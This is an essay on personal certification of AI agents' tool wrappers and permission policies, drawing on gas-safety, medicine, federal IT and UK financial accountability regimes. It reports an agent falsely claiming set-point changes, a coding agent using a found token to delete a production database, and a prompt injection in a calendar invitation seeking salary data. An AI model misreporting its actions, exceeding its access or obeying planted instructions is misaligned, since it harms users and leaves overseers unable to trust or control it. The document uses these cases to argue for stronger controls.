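# Personal Accountability for the Tools That AI Agents Are Allowed to Use

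## Tool wrappers, permission policies and certifying signatures

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a multi-step task by calling tools, with limited human direction. A tool is an outside function that the model can call to do something such as query a database, use an email account, make a payment or operate a valve. Before an agent starts work, someone has to decide which tools it may call and within what limits. Under one proposal, a named and qualified person would certify that decision and be accountable for it, as professional engineers are for the drawings they seal.

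The decision matters more now because agents increasingly change things as well as read them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Some of these tools read data, some analyse it, and some act by editing files, sending emails, transferring money or steering drones. The action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over that period. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

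Tool wrappers and permission policies sit between the model and the outside world. A tool wrapper is the code and description that let an agent call an outside function and that check what the agent sends. A permission policy is the set of rules for which tools the agent may call, on what data, within what limits and with whose approval. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. A certifier is a person who signs to say that a wrapper or policy is fit for a stated use. The certificate is that signed statement, with its scope, evidence, conditions and expiry date.

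### The path of a tool call

Take an invented gas utility that has put an agent to work in its control room. The agent watches one district of the pipe network and has three tools: it can read pressure sensors, draft work orders for repair crews, and change the set point of a regulator. A regulator is a valve assembly that holds the gas downstream of it at a chosen pressure, and the set point is that pressure. If the pressure is too low, appliances at the far end of the district go out. If it is too high, it strains pipes and fittings. The utility's permission policy has six rules:

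1. The agent may read every pressure sensor in the northern district at any time.
2. The agent may draft work orders. A dispatcher must release each one before a crew acts on it.
3. The agent may change the set points of the twelve regulators on the attached list, and only to values between 180 and 220 kilopascals (kPa).
4. A change of up to 5 kPa needs no approval, as long as the day's changes to that regulator add up to no more than 10 kPa.
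5. Any other change within the range in rule 3 needs the approval of the duty engineer.
6. The software refuses every call that these rules do not allow.

The rules are strictest for the set-point tool because it changes something outside the agent. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on agents for electricity networks, calls such tools write tools and distinguishes them from read tools, which only retrieve or compute. It recommends requiring simulation, rule checks or human approval before write tools are used.

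On a cold evening the sensor at the far end of the district shows falling pressure, and the model concludes that regulator 7 should go from 200 to 208 kPa. The model can only produce text, so instead of moving a valve it writes a proposed call with the name of the set-point tool, the regulator's number and the new value. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the standard that governs this step, every tool comes with a name, a description and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool.

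The wrapper then checks that regulator 7 exists and that 208 is a number, in the right unit, and a pressure that the station can physically hold. The protocol requires servers that offer tools to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. For laboratory instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly advises developers never to rely on the agent to respect physical limits, and to write those limits into the tool unless the equipment's own control software already enforces them.

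If the arguments pass, the permission policy decides. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, writes the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the current state of the system and P for the policy in force. The state matters because of rules like the fourth one above. A rise of 4 kPa is allowed at noon, but the same rise at six o'clock needs the duty engineer if the regulator has already moved 8 kPa that day. The proposed rise to 208 kPa is more than 5 kPa, so the outcome is PROMPT and the software asks a person.

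Execution then pauses until someone approves the call, as *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call; it is stricter about input checks. The duty engineer who approves the change to regulator 7 approves only that call, whereas a certifier's signature would cover the rule that sent the call to the engineer and would have let a smaller change through.

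The wrapper now writes the new value to the station's controller and reads it back. Industrial equipment usually has its own protection too, and a relief valve at the station would open at a dangerous pressure no matter who had requested it. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for research beamlines that also keeps the agent and its tools outside the safety systems, because those systems block an unsafe command whether it comes from a model or a person.

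The last element is the log, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping in storage that the agent cannot alter. It should record the instruction behind the call, the chain of authority for it, the arguments, the result, the rule that decided whether to allow the call, and any approval. Few deployers seem to manage this. In a 2026 industry survey cited in the paper, only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

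Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built nearly this whole path on a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Every agent command went through one piece of code, which checked that the set point was on the allowed list, the value was in range, no person had recently written to the plant, and the change respected limits on step size, hourly and cumulative movement, and waiting time. The code then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command. Over 14 runs, 61 agent commands reached this code, and it refused 25. Fifteen named a set point that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate partly reflects the design, since Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but let them discover the limits by being refused. The agents still reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs.

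Their runs also show why the wrapper, not the model, has to produce the log. In one run, the agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five set-point changes in that time, four of them with read-back values.

For a gas main, enforcing the rules in code is safer than putting them in the model's instructions and trusting it to ask, because a few lines of code can stop an unapproved call every time it passes through the wrapper. Models given written rules rarely skip a required approval, but they do not ask every time. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), which used short and controlled tasks, models with a written policy acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases. They were much worse at acting when the policy let them, getting 73.5% of those cases right.

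### Three sources of harm

If something goes wrong in the northern district, the cause may be the wrapper, the policy or the model's judgement. The difference matters a good deal for a certifier.

A faulty wrapper can turn a reasonable request, which the policy was right to allow, into a dangerous command. For example, the agent asks to raise the pressure from 200 to 205 kPa, which rule 4 allows. The controller at one older station takes values in pounds per square inch, but the wrapper passes on the number 205 without converting it. 205 psi is almost seven times the intended pressure, and only the relief valve now protects the pipes.

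Similar faults are common in real tool software. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined bug reports from 473 actively maintained projects and confirmed 833 faults that occurred while the software was running. They found tools that failed to validate their inputs, tools that reported success after the underlying operation had failed, settings that the software accepted and then ignored, and calls that ran without any check of the caller's permissions. Of the 55 developers they surveyed, 73% had encountered faults in tool execution and 40% in authorization. Bug reports cannot establish how often a given call goes wrong.

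A policy can also grant too much. Without the daily limit in rule 4, the agent could move a regulator from 180 to 220 kPa in eight small steps overnight without anyone's approval, even if the wrapper worked correctly. This limit is easy to forget because each step looks harmless, but it accounted for nine of the refusals in Joo and Kim's plant.

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, or set of access rights, for a December 2025 interruption to a service that shows customers their cloud spending. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also describes the *Financial Times* report that Amazon was answering, which said the company's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working in. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose badly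 while its access rights are too wide, and the harm then results from both. One of Amazon's remedies addressed permissions by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

Finally, the model may judge badly within its permissions. Low pressure at the far end of a district often means high demand, but it can also mean a broken main, where a higher set point pushes more gas out of the break. If the agent mistakes a broken main for high demand and raises regulator 7 by 5 kPa, everything a certifier could have signed for still works: the wrapper checks the arguments correctly, rule 4 allows the call, the valve moves and the log is accurate.

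A certificate for tools therefore directly addresses only faulty wrappers and over-generous policies, though it can indirectly limit the damage from bad judgement. According to Stein, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether the misbehaviour causes harm. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a planted sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The agent follows this instruction and proposes two calls, one to fetch the salary and one to send the email. The software refuses both because the user had delegated only the reading of a calendar, so it does not need to detect the trick. A check in the email wrapper alone would have worked less well, because it could block all outside addresses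 but could not distinguish this message from one the user had asked for.

A bad policy is harder to tell apart from the model's bad judgement after an accident than before one. Any harmful call that got through a working wrapper was one the policy allowed, so a critic can always say the policy was too permissive. Unless a certificate states in advance how much discretion the policy leaves to the model, the person who signed it could be held responsible for every mistake the model makes.

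Some accidents also involve access that the permission policy doesn't cover. In April 2026, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. This erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption. The agent showed poor judgement, but the token made the deletion possible. A policy that limits an agent to certain tools gives little protection if the agent can read credentials for others.

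### The parts of a certification regime

"Certification" can mean anything from a ticked box to a licensed professional's seal. It helps to divide the idea into six parts, because a regime can be strict about one part and require nothing of substance for another.

| Part | What it settles | At the gas utility |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the signature covers | One version of the set-point wrapper and the six rules, for use in the northern district |
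| Signatory | Which individual signs | A named engineer, as opposed to "the control room" |
| Qualification | What that person must know, and who vouches for it | Knowledge of gas networks and of software, with a licence or an employer's assessment behind it |
| Evidence | What that person must have examined | Tests of unit conversion and of refused calls; an analysis of what the widest permitted changes could do |
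| Legal effect | What the signature permits | The utility may switch on the set-point tool only with a valid certificate |
| Sanction | What follows if the signatory was careless | Loss of the licence, a fine, or a claim for damages |

The duty engineer's approval of a single call already has an object, a signatory and an effect (the valve does not move without it), but it usually has no evidence attached. Farrag and Saber (2026) observe in *Where Accountability Lives* that a code review records that someone with authority performed an act, but not what that person understood. The same is true of this kind of approval, and requiring evidence is meant to close that gap.

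The signature's legal effect, the sanction behind it and the definition of what it certifies depend on one another. If the signature has no legal effect, a manager in a hurry can treat it as advice and switch the tool on anyway. If it has legal effect but carries no sanction, the certifier who reads the least costs the least to hire. If the sanction is severe but what is being certified is vague, the signature is a trap for the signatory, because nobody can say afterwards what they promised.

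### Accountability, liability and doing the work

It is easy to confuse having to explain what happened, having to compensate the victims, and having done the work that went wrong. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate its victims.

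They take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. A claim of accountability therefore needs to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. At the gas utility, for example, the certifier might be accountable to the utility and the public safety authority for the fitness of the wrapper and the policy, at inspections and after any incident.

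Liability means owing damages or a penalty, and it can fall on someone who has done nothing wrong. Under strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour for harms with many contributors, victims receive compensation without having to prove fault. The gas utility might owe money to every household in the street, while the certifier might owe nothing but still have to explain the signature to a licensing board. The contractor who wrote the faulty unit conversion may never face either the households or the board. In a small firm, one person could hold all of these roles. Contracts can shift the cost from one company to another without changing who has to explain.

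The usual reason for naming an individual is the problem of many hands, which is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who was responsible for what. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the case, found it hard to blame any single person. An agent's tools involve at least as many people, among them the model's developer, the wrapper's programmer, the policy's writer and the engineer on duty, and a certificate picks out one person beforehand.

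Identifying a person does not make it fair to blame them. The encyclopedia gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. A certifier needs both the formal authority to allow or refuse and the capacity to understand the decision well enough, in the time available, to answer for it. An engineer who gets forty wrappers to sign on a Friday afternoon has the authority but probably not the capacity, yet the certificate will still name that engineer if a main ruptures the following week.

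## How an engineer's seal and similar certificates work

Under US engineering law, a licensed engineer may seal a drawing only after controlling and supervising the work behind it, and a licensing board can punish an engineer who breaks this rule. The seal is a useful model for a certificate on an agent's tools because it covers one particular piece of work, so anyone can later ask what the signatory knew about it. Much engineering work is exempt from the rule, and one of the exemptions became a national issue after gas explosions in Massachusetts in 2018.

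### Who may seal, and on what terms

Each US state licenses its own professional engineers. The usual path is an accredited four-year degree, an exam on engineering fundamentals, four years of increasingly responsible work under a licensed engineer, and an exam on engineering practice. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2016), a template from the national council of state licensing boards, specifies what experience counts. For example, years spent selling equipment count only if the job required engineering principles.

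To seal a drawing, an engineer must be licensed and must have been in responsible charge of the work, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised it. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or have authority over the people who make them. Someone who only reviews drawings after others have finished them is not in responsible charge, however careful the review.

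Engineers can supervise work remotely. NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment* (2024), from North Carolina's licensing board, accepts communication other than in person, and the board has dropped the word "employee" from its rule. The rule still requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work. Utah's statute, as reposted by Counsel Stack, is looser in that it lets an engineer seal a plan prepared by another licensed engineer or an architect, if the engineer first reviews it thoroughly and makes any necessary corrections.

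The meaning of the seal also varies a little. According to a 50-state survey by the law firm Baker Donelson, an engineer who signs and seals a document in Alabama certifies that they are competent in the subject and responsible for the work product. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 10-0061* treats the seal as evidence that the person in responsible charge holds a licence. Neither wording guarantees that the design is right, but the engineer cannot excuse an error by saying that someone else drew the design or that the subject was unfamiliar.

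Engineers call it plan-stamping when someone seals a design without having been responsible for it. NSPE's ethics board discussed a public agency that had hired a firm for design work without giving the firm's engineer full responsibility for the design. The board thought that the agency should not expect that engineer to seal the drawings, and that the agency's own engineers were better placed to do so. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping* describes a less clear case, in which an engineer who had followed the design of a piece of equipment had never worked on it with the engineer who was supposed to be in responsible charge. That did not prove plan-stamping, since the engineer who signed might have known the equipment well enough, but it left real doubt about who had been responsible for the design.

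A licensing board can discipline a careless or dishonest signatory. NCEES's *Model Law* (1999) lists revocation, suspension, refusal to renew, probation, fines and reprimands. An engineer can lose the licence for incompetence alone, without proof of bad faith, according to NCEES's *NTSB report on gas explosion emphasizes role of engineering licensure*. An engineer who loses a licence loses it for every employer in the state, and this risk provides a reason that a company rule could not for refusing a manager's request.

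State laws exempt most engineers from these requirements. Writing in NSPE's magazine in 2019, Danielle Boykin counted 53 states and territories with some exemption. The exemptions cover engineers who work under a licensed engineer, employees of public utilities, federal and state government engineers, and in-house engineers at manufacturers and other businesses. An NSPE task force concluded that unlicensed engineers do the overwhelming majority of engineering. If writing a tool wrapper counted as engineering, a software company's programmers would presumably be covered by the in-house exemption.

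NSPE wants legislatures to end these exemptions. It argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have both technical expertise and "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". NSPE represents the people who would get the extra work, which is a reason to discount its advocacy somewhat, but the gas explosions are a powerful example in its favor.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

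On the afternoon of 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, north of Boston. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old sitting in a vehicle and sent 22 people to hospital. The authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave their homes, and many customers had no gas for three months. The fullest account is *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents.

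The operator, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Fourteen regulator stations fed the network, and each cut the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi. Each station had two regulators in series, one of them a backup. A regulator measures the downstream pressure through a sensing line, a small pipe connected to the main, and opens further when that pressure falls. Houses on a low-pressure network have no regulators of their own, so only the stations protected them from high pressure.

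At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines for both regulators still ran to the iron main. This did no harm while the iron and plastic mains were connected. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew half a mile away closed the valves between the two mains and cut the bypass pipe, as its instructions required. Pressure in the abandoned iron main fell, so both regulators opened fully and high-pressure gas flowed into the live plastic main. More than an hour later, a gauge at a nearby house still read 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure.

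The fault was in the engineering department's work package (its drawings and step-by-step procedures), which had no step for moving the sensing lines. The crew had followed its instructions, and the regulators had worked as designed.

The engineer who prepared the package could not easily have found those lines, because neither the company's digital map nor the station drawings showed them. Six other sets of records had information about them, including a book of valves, some old maps, and diagrams that technicians carried in their vehicles. The measurement and regulation department looked after the regulators, but one of its supervisors said of requests to mark the lines at many stations, "We can't really help them because we don't know where they are."

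This field engineer had about a year's experience when he took on the project in 2015, and he was not yet eligible for the professional licensing examination. He had completed company training that covered sensing lines. He told investigators that his packages usually addressed sensing lines only when a project replaced a regulator station or its vault. In a later affidavit, he said he had spoken to the measurement and regulation department and believed afterward that he needed to do nothing more. No record of the conversation exists.

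Other people knew that the lines had to move. In October 2016 the construction leader in Lawrence emailed the measurement and regulation department about "eventually moving the static lines [sensing lines] to the new outlet piping". A contract inspector later swore that he had discussed the move with the construction leader. Nobody wrote a work order for it. The company blamed a long delay in the project, during which almost all the staff had changed. The NTSB rejected this explanation because the same package would have caused the same accident two years earlier.

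Columbia Gas held constructability reviews for the project, in which departments check a plan for conflicts and omissions before work starts. Engineering and construction had to sign the review form, but signing was optional for the measurement and regulation department, and nobody there signed. The construction leader signed in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017 without objecting to the missing work order, even though he had written the email about moving the lines. The December signatures are on the January form, and the company had no other evidence that a third review took place.

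Three engineering managers also signed off on the project, and two of them held professional engineers' licences. The leader of field engineering said that he did not "look at every single step of the process" on every project. The director, who approved projects costing over $1 million, said his reviews were even less detailed. Massachusetts exempted utilities from the sealing requirement, so neither had to seal anything, and neither was in responsible charge.

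The company's parent, NiSource, had also described the danger in a 2015 notice, after a sister company's crew in Frankfort, Kentucky, narrowly missed a sensing line while digging in 2014. The notice explained that a regulator would open if its sensing line broke or lost contact with the main, and that this "may lead to a catastrophic event". But it required staff to consult the measurement and regulation department only about digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away. A similar accident had happened in El Paso in 1977, when another company isolated a section of iron main with the sensing lines still attached and overpressurised more than 750 customers' service lines.

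In November 2018, before its final report, the NTSB published *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), which urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for public utilities and require a professional engineer's seal on their drawings. Six days later Governor Charlie Baker (2018), in *An Act to Ensure the Safety and Soundness*, asked legislators to require a certified engineer's approval of gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. He signed the law on 31 December. The version passed by the Massachusetts Legislature (2018) removed the exemption only for risky work by gas companies. This was narrower than the NTSB's recommendation on public utilities, but the board accepted it.

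In September 2019, the NTSB wrote to governors asking 31 states to remove their exemptions for gas projects (NTSB, 2019). Robert Hall, who oversaw the board's pipeline investigations, complained at its meeting that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while those 31 let people design gas systems without a licence or even an engineering degree (CBS News, *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*, 2019). The board later corrected the number of states to 34. NSPE had counted only 16 states with an exemption for public utilities. The counts may differ because broader industrial exemptions can also cover a gas company.

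### Whether a seal would have caught the error

The NTSB's urgent report said that a full constructability review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. The review may have mattered more than the seal, because it would have brought in the people who looked after the sensing lines. The final report's formal finding on seals claims less, saying that a stamp would show that an accredited professional with the right skills had approved the plans. The board's statement of probable cause blames weak engineering management and does not mention licences.

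If Columbia Gas had simply added a stamp to its existing procedure, the leader of field engineering could have supplied it. He held a Massachusetts licence and had first worked for the company's predecessor in the 1980s, yet he signed off on the project. A stamp on the same high-level review would have shown who missed the sensing lines, which the ordinary signatures already showed.

Responsible charge would have required much more of him. He would have had to supervise the decisions in the package as the field engineer made them, including the order of the steps, which was where the mistake lay. The digital map would not have shown him the lines, but an experienced engineer knows that a regulator must sense pressure from somewhere and has a reason to ask where. It is less clear whether he had time to ask. He oversaw nine engineers across two operations centres, in a year when the company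 planned to replace 58 miles of pipe.

Other measures could have prevented the accident regardless of who signed. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part could fail and what would follow, would have identified the danger. A technician at the station could have closed the valves as the pressure rose. NiSource has since begun installing automatic pressure-control equipment on all its low-pressure networks. This equipment is probably the most dependable remedy because it does not require anyone to foresee this particular mistake.

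Some objections to the NTSB's campaign concern the licence rather than expert review itself. The American Public Gas Association (APGA), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the proper knowledge should approve drawings that affect safety. But APGA (2019) denied that a professional engineer's licence was the only way to establish that knowledge. The accident gives this some support, since two of the managers who missed the problem were licensed. NSPE itself conceded that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident, and that unlicensed engineers are not necessarily incompetent.

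An engineer would have had a good chance of catching the omission by taking responsible charge of the work and involving the regulator specialists, but very little chance by only stamping it. One accident cannot show whether sealing makes gas networks safer overall.

The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Use of Professional Engineers for Gas Utility Work* requires an engineer who stamps a gas company's plans to have both a licence and "Sufficient Knowledge". It defines this as an understanding of gas facilities in general and of that company's design, operations, standards and procedures. The company must keep the stamped documents while the pipe is in use and for at least five years after abandoning it.

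The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021) describes further requirements directly relevant to what went wrong in Lawrence. The engineer and the company must make sure the plans put the steps in the right order. Each stamped plan must belong to a package for a specific site, so nobody may stamp a generic plan. In an emergency, work can start without a stamp, but the company must obtain one once the danger is over and service is back.

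The same order records a long argument over what an engineer would be signing. Gas companies wanted to limit "plans" to drawings used to approve the pipes and fittings that hold the gas at its maximum pressure. The department found this too narrow. It preferred a definition from an association of engineering firms, which covers final drawings, specifications, reports and project-specific procedures, but not drafts. Under the gas companies' definition, the tie-in procedure that caused the explosions might not have needed a stamp. The companies also asked to be allowed to seek exceptions for whole types of work. The department refused and said each exception must relate to a specific incident or occurrence.

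ACEC/MA (2019), the state association of engineering firms, opposed applying the law to projects already under way, because engineers would have to stamp documents they had neither created nor supervised. Northeast Gas Association (2023), a trade body for gas companies, told the regulator that design work was taking longer, partly because of the engineer's review. The association was resisting further regulation and so had an interest in saying this, but a careful review should take extra time.

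### Medicines, federal computers and the power grid

Three other regimes are more closely related to software or access control. They differ from the engineer's seal mainly in what the signatory claims.

In the European Union, no manufacturer can release a batch of medicine for sale until a Qualified Person has certified it. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on human medicines, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one such person permanently available. The job normally requires a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine, biology or a related subject, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. For each batch, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and tested the batch in line with the law and the marketing authorisation. That authorisation is the regulator's approval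 of the product, and it specifies the medicine's contents, how the company makes it and which tests it must pass. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

The Qualified Person does not have to supervise production. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets the Qualified Person rely on other people's checks and on the company's quality system, as long as there are continuing grounds for trusting them. An engineer who worked this way would be plan stamping, which means sealing work the engineer did not supervise. The difference is that the marketing authorisation already defines a correct batch, so the Qualified Person compares a finished product with an approved description, whereas the engineer answers for design decisions that nobody has approved yet.

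An authorizing official in the US government makes a more modest claim, which is that the risk of operating an information system is acceptable. This senior official must make and sign that decision before a federal agency puts the system into operation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the process in its Special Publication 800-37. The official receives a security and privacy plan, an assessor's report on whether the controls work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can then authorize the system, with or without conditions, or refuse. Staff may prepare these documents, but the official cannot delegate the decision.

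So a federal system can go live with known faults. The signature means that a named person with enough authority has seen the list of faults and accepted the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The authorisation either has an end date or continues under regular monitoring, and the official can halt a running system if the risk becomes unacceptable. NIST asks that the official be senior and understand the risks, but its framework includes no examination and no licence that could be revoked.

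The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage electricity grid. It requires each company covered by its cyber security rules to name one senior manager with overall responsibility for following them. Under its standard CIP-003, that manager must approve the company's cyber security policies at least once every 15 months. The manager can delegate some other approvals, but only in writing, and the company must document a change of manager within 30 days.

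A companion standard, CIP-004, covers something very like a permission policy. For its more important control systems, a company must authorise each person's electronic access according to need. It must check every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation on record, and every 15 months that their privileges are still correct. The senior manager does not have to sign each grant, and in this respect resembles the senior managers whom UK financial regulators hold responsible for an area of business. The company pays any financial penalties, which in the United States can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

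| Regime | Object signed | Frequency | Qualification | Power to refuse | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US engineer's seal | The final plans or specifications for a project | Once for each final document | State licence, and responsible charge of the work | Yes; where the law requires a seal, the plans cannot be used without it | Reprimand, fine, suspension or loss of licence |
| EU Qualified Person | One batch of medicine | Every batch | Degree and practical experience set by law | Yes; the batch cannot go on sale | Suspension or professional discipline under national rules |
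| US authorizing official | The operation of an information system at an accepted level of risk | Before first use, then at expiry or under continuing review | Seniority and authority; no licence | Yes; can also halt a running system | No penalty specific to the role |
| Grid security senior manager | The company's cyber security policies | At least every 15 months | Senior authority; no licence | Can withhold approval, but the company must still meet the deadline | Penalties on the company |

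A single signature can last for the life of a pipe only because the pipe stays roughly as drawn. When the pipe changes, as in Lawrence, the company needs a new plan and a new signature. A batch of medicine also stays the same, since nobody adds an ingredient after the tests. Computer systems get new software and new users all the time, so the federal and grid regimes rely on expiry dates, monitoring and repeated approval. Those safeguards would carry over easily to an agent's permission policy.

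The Qualified Person can rely on other people's checks only because there is a settled standard. A tool wrapper has no equivalent of a marketing authorisation, so a certifier could not simply compare it with an approved description, even though a deployer can make it about as stable as a batch of tablets by freezing it at one version. The alternative is responsible charge, which would be hard to satisfy for a wrapper downloaded from an outside developer, because reviewing it after the fact would not meet NSPE's definition. Utah's more generous rule would help only if the developer also held a licence.

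## Senior managers who answer for an area of business, including its AI

In UK finance, a senior manager answers for an area of business, such as lending or operations, including any AI agents that work in it. The manager is accountable even without signing anything, unlike an engineer, who answers for the drawings they seal. British banks and insurers therefore already have a named person who answers for most of what their agents do, but it is unclear how well that person has to understand the agents' permissions.

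### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, and by 2019 it covered most of the financial sector. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

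A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The firm sends a statement of responsibilities with its application, which describes what that person will answer for. If something goes wrong, the regulator looks first at this statement to find out whose area it was.

The certification part covers less senior staff whose jobs could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The regulators do not approve these people. As HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains, the firm must assess whether each of them is fit and proper for the job, issue a certificate, and repeat this every year. This certificate attests to a person's fitness for a job, unlike a certificate for a tool wrapper, which would attest to a piece of work.

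Most employees must also follow conduct rules, and senior managers must follow extra ones. The extra rules require them to take reasonable steps to make sure that their business is under effective control and complies with regulation. They must also delegate only to suitable people and oversee what those people do.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulator can act against a senior manager who breaches the conduct rules or the duty of responsibility. A manager breaches that duty when the firm has broken a rule in their area and they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator can fine or publicly censure the manager, restrict or suspend their approval, or ban them from the industry.

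A bad outcome alone is not enough to hold a manager personally responsible. The regulator has to prove that the manager's steps fell short, and the FCA's guidance on the conduct rules emphasises "personal culpability", which depends on whether the conduct was deliberate or below a reasonable standard. In practice, a manager who kept no record of what they did will find it hard to answer the charge.

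### Applying the regime to AI in 2026

The regulators have consistently said that these rules already cover AI. According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, the FCA treats AI, like other technology, as a matter for the chief operations and chief risk functions. It also holds each senior manager responsible for AI in their own area. Both regulators told Parliament that firms did not need a separate senior manager for AI.

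In a report on 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were doing too little about the risks of AI and asked them to run AI-specific stress tests. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. Reuters (2026) described this as a question of how far managers should understand the systems they oversee. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools. In Addleshaw Goddard's reading, the evidence also suggested that worry about personal liability was slowing adoption in places.

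The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI might change retail finance. His report, which the FCA published on 6 July, sorts uses of AI into five levels of autonomy, each named after the person's role. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes his description of people moving towards "setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes produced by AI".

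| Level | Division of work | Example: suspected fraud on a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks for a summary of the month's transactions |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | They work through the case in turns |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the person decides | The AI suggests freezing the account, and the analyst decides |
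| Approver | The AI prepares or starts an action and the person authorises it | The AI prepares the freeze, and the analyst releases it |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors the results | The AI freezes the account, and the analyst watches the totals |

A single permission policy can put the same person at two of these levels. At the gas utility, the duty engineer was an approver for large pressure changes and an observer for small ones. The fourth rule set the threshold at 5 kPa, and whoever chose that number decided how much the engineer would see.

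Mills found the regime under most strain when people only monitor an AI that acts within limits. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), he argued that it may still be clear who is accountable in such cases, but that person has more trouble exercising control and proving that they did. He also thought that human review worked only if reviewers had the right information and could question what the AI produced, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Firms would have to decide where to require approval, what reviewers should see, and how to record their challenges.

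His report did not change the rules for AI or recommend new ones, but it did pass on requests for clearer guidance on "reasonable steps". The FCA had already promised examples of good and poor practice, and it published them on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing on its supervision of firms and its own testing programmes. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA also warned firms about relying too heavily on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

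A month later, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples shone "little light on regulatory expectations" (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA published another page, on agents. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), its main message was a reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. That confirms who answers for an agent, which few firms had disputed, but leaves open how much they must do.

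### Existing rules and the complaint of uncertainty

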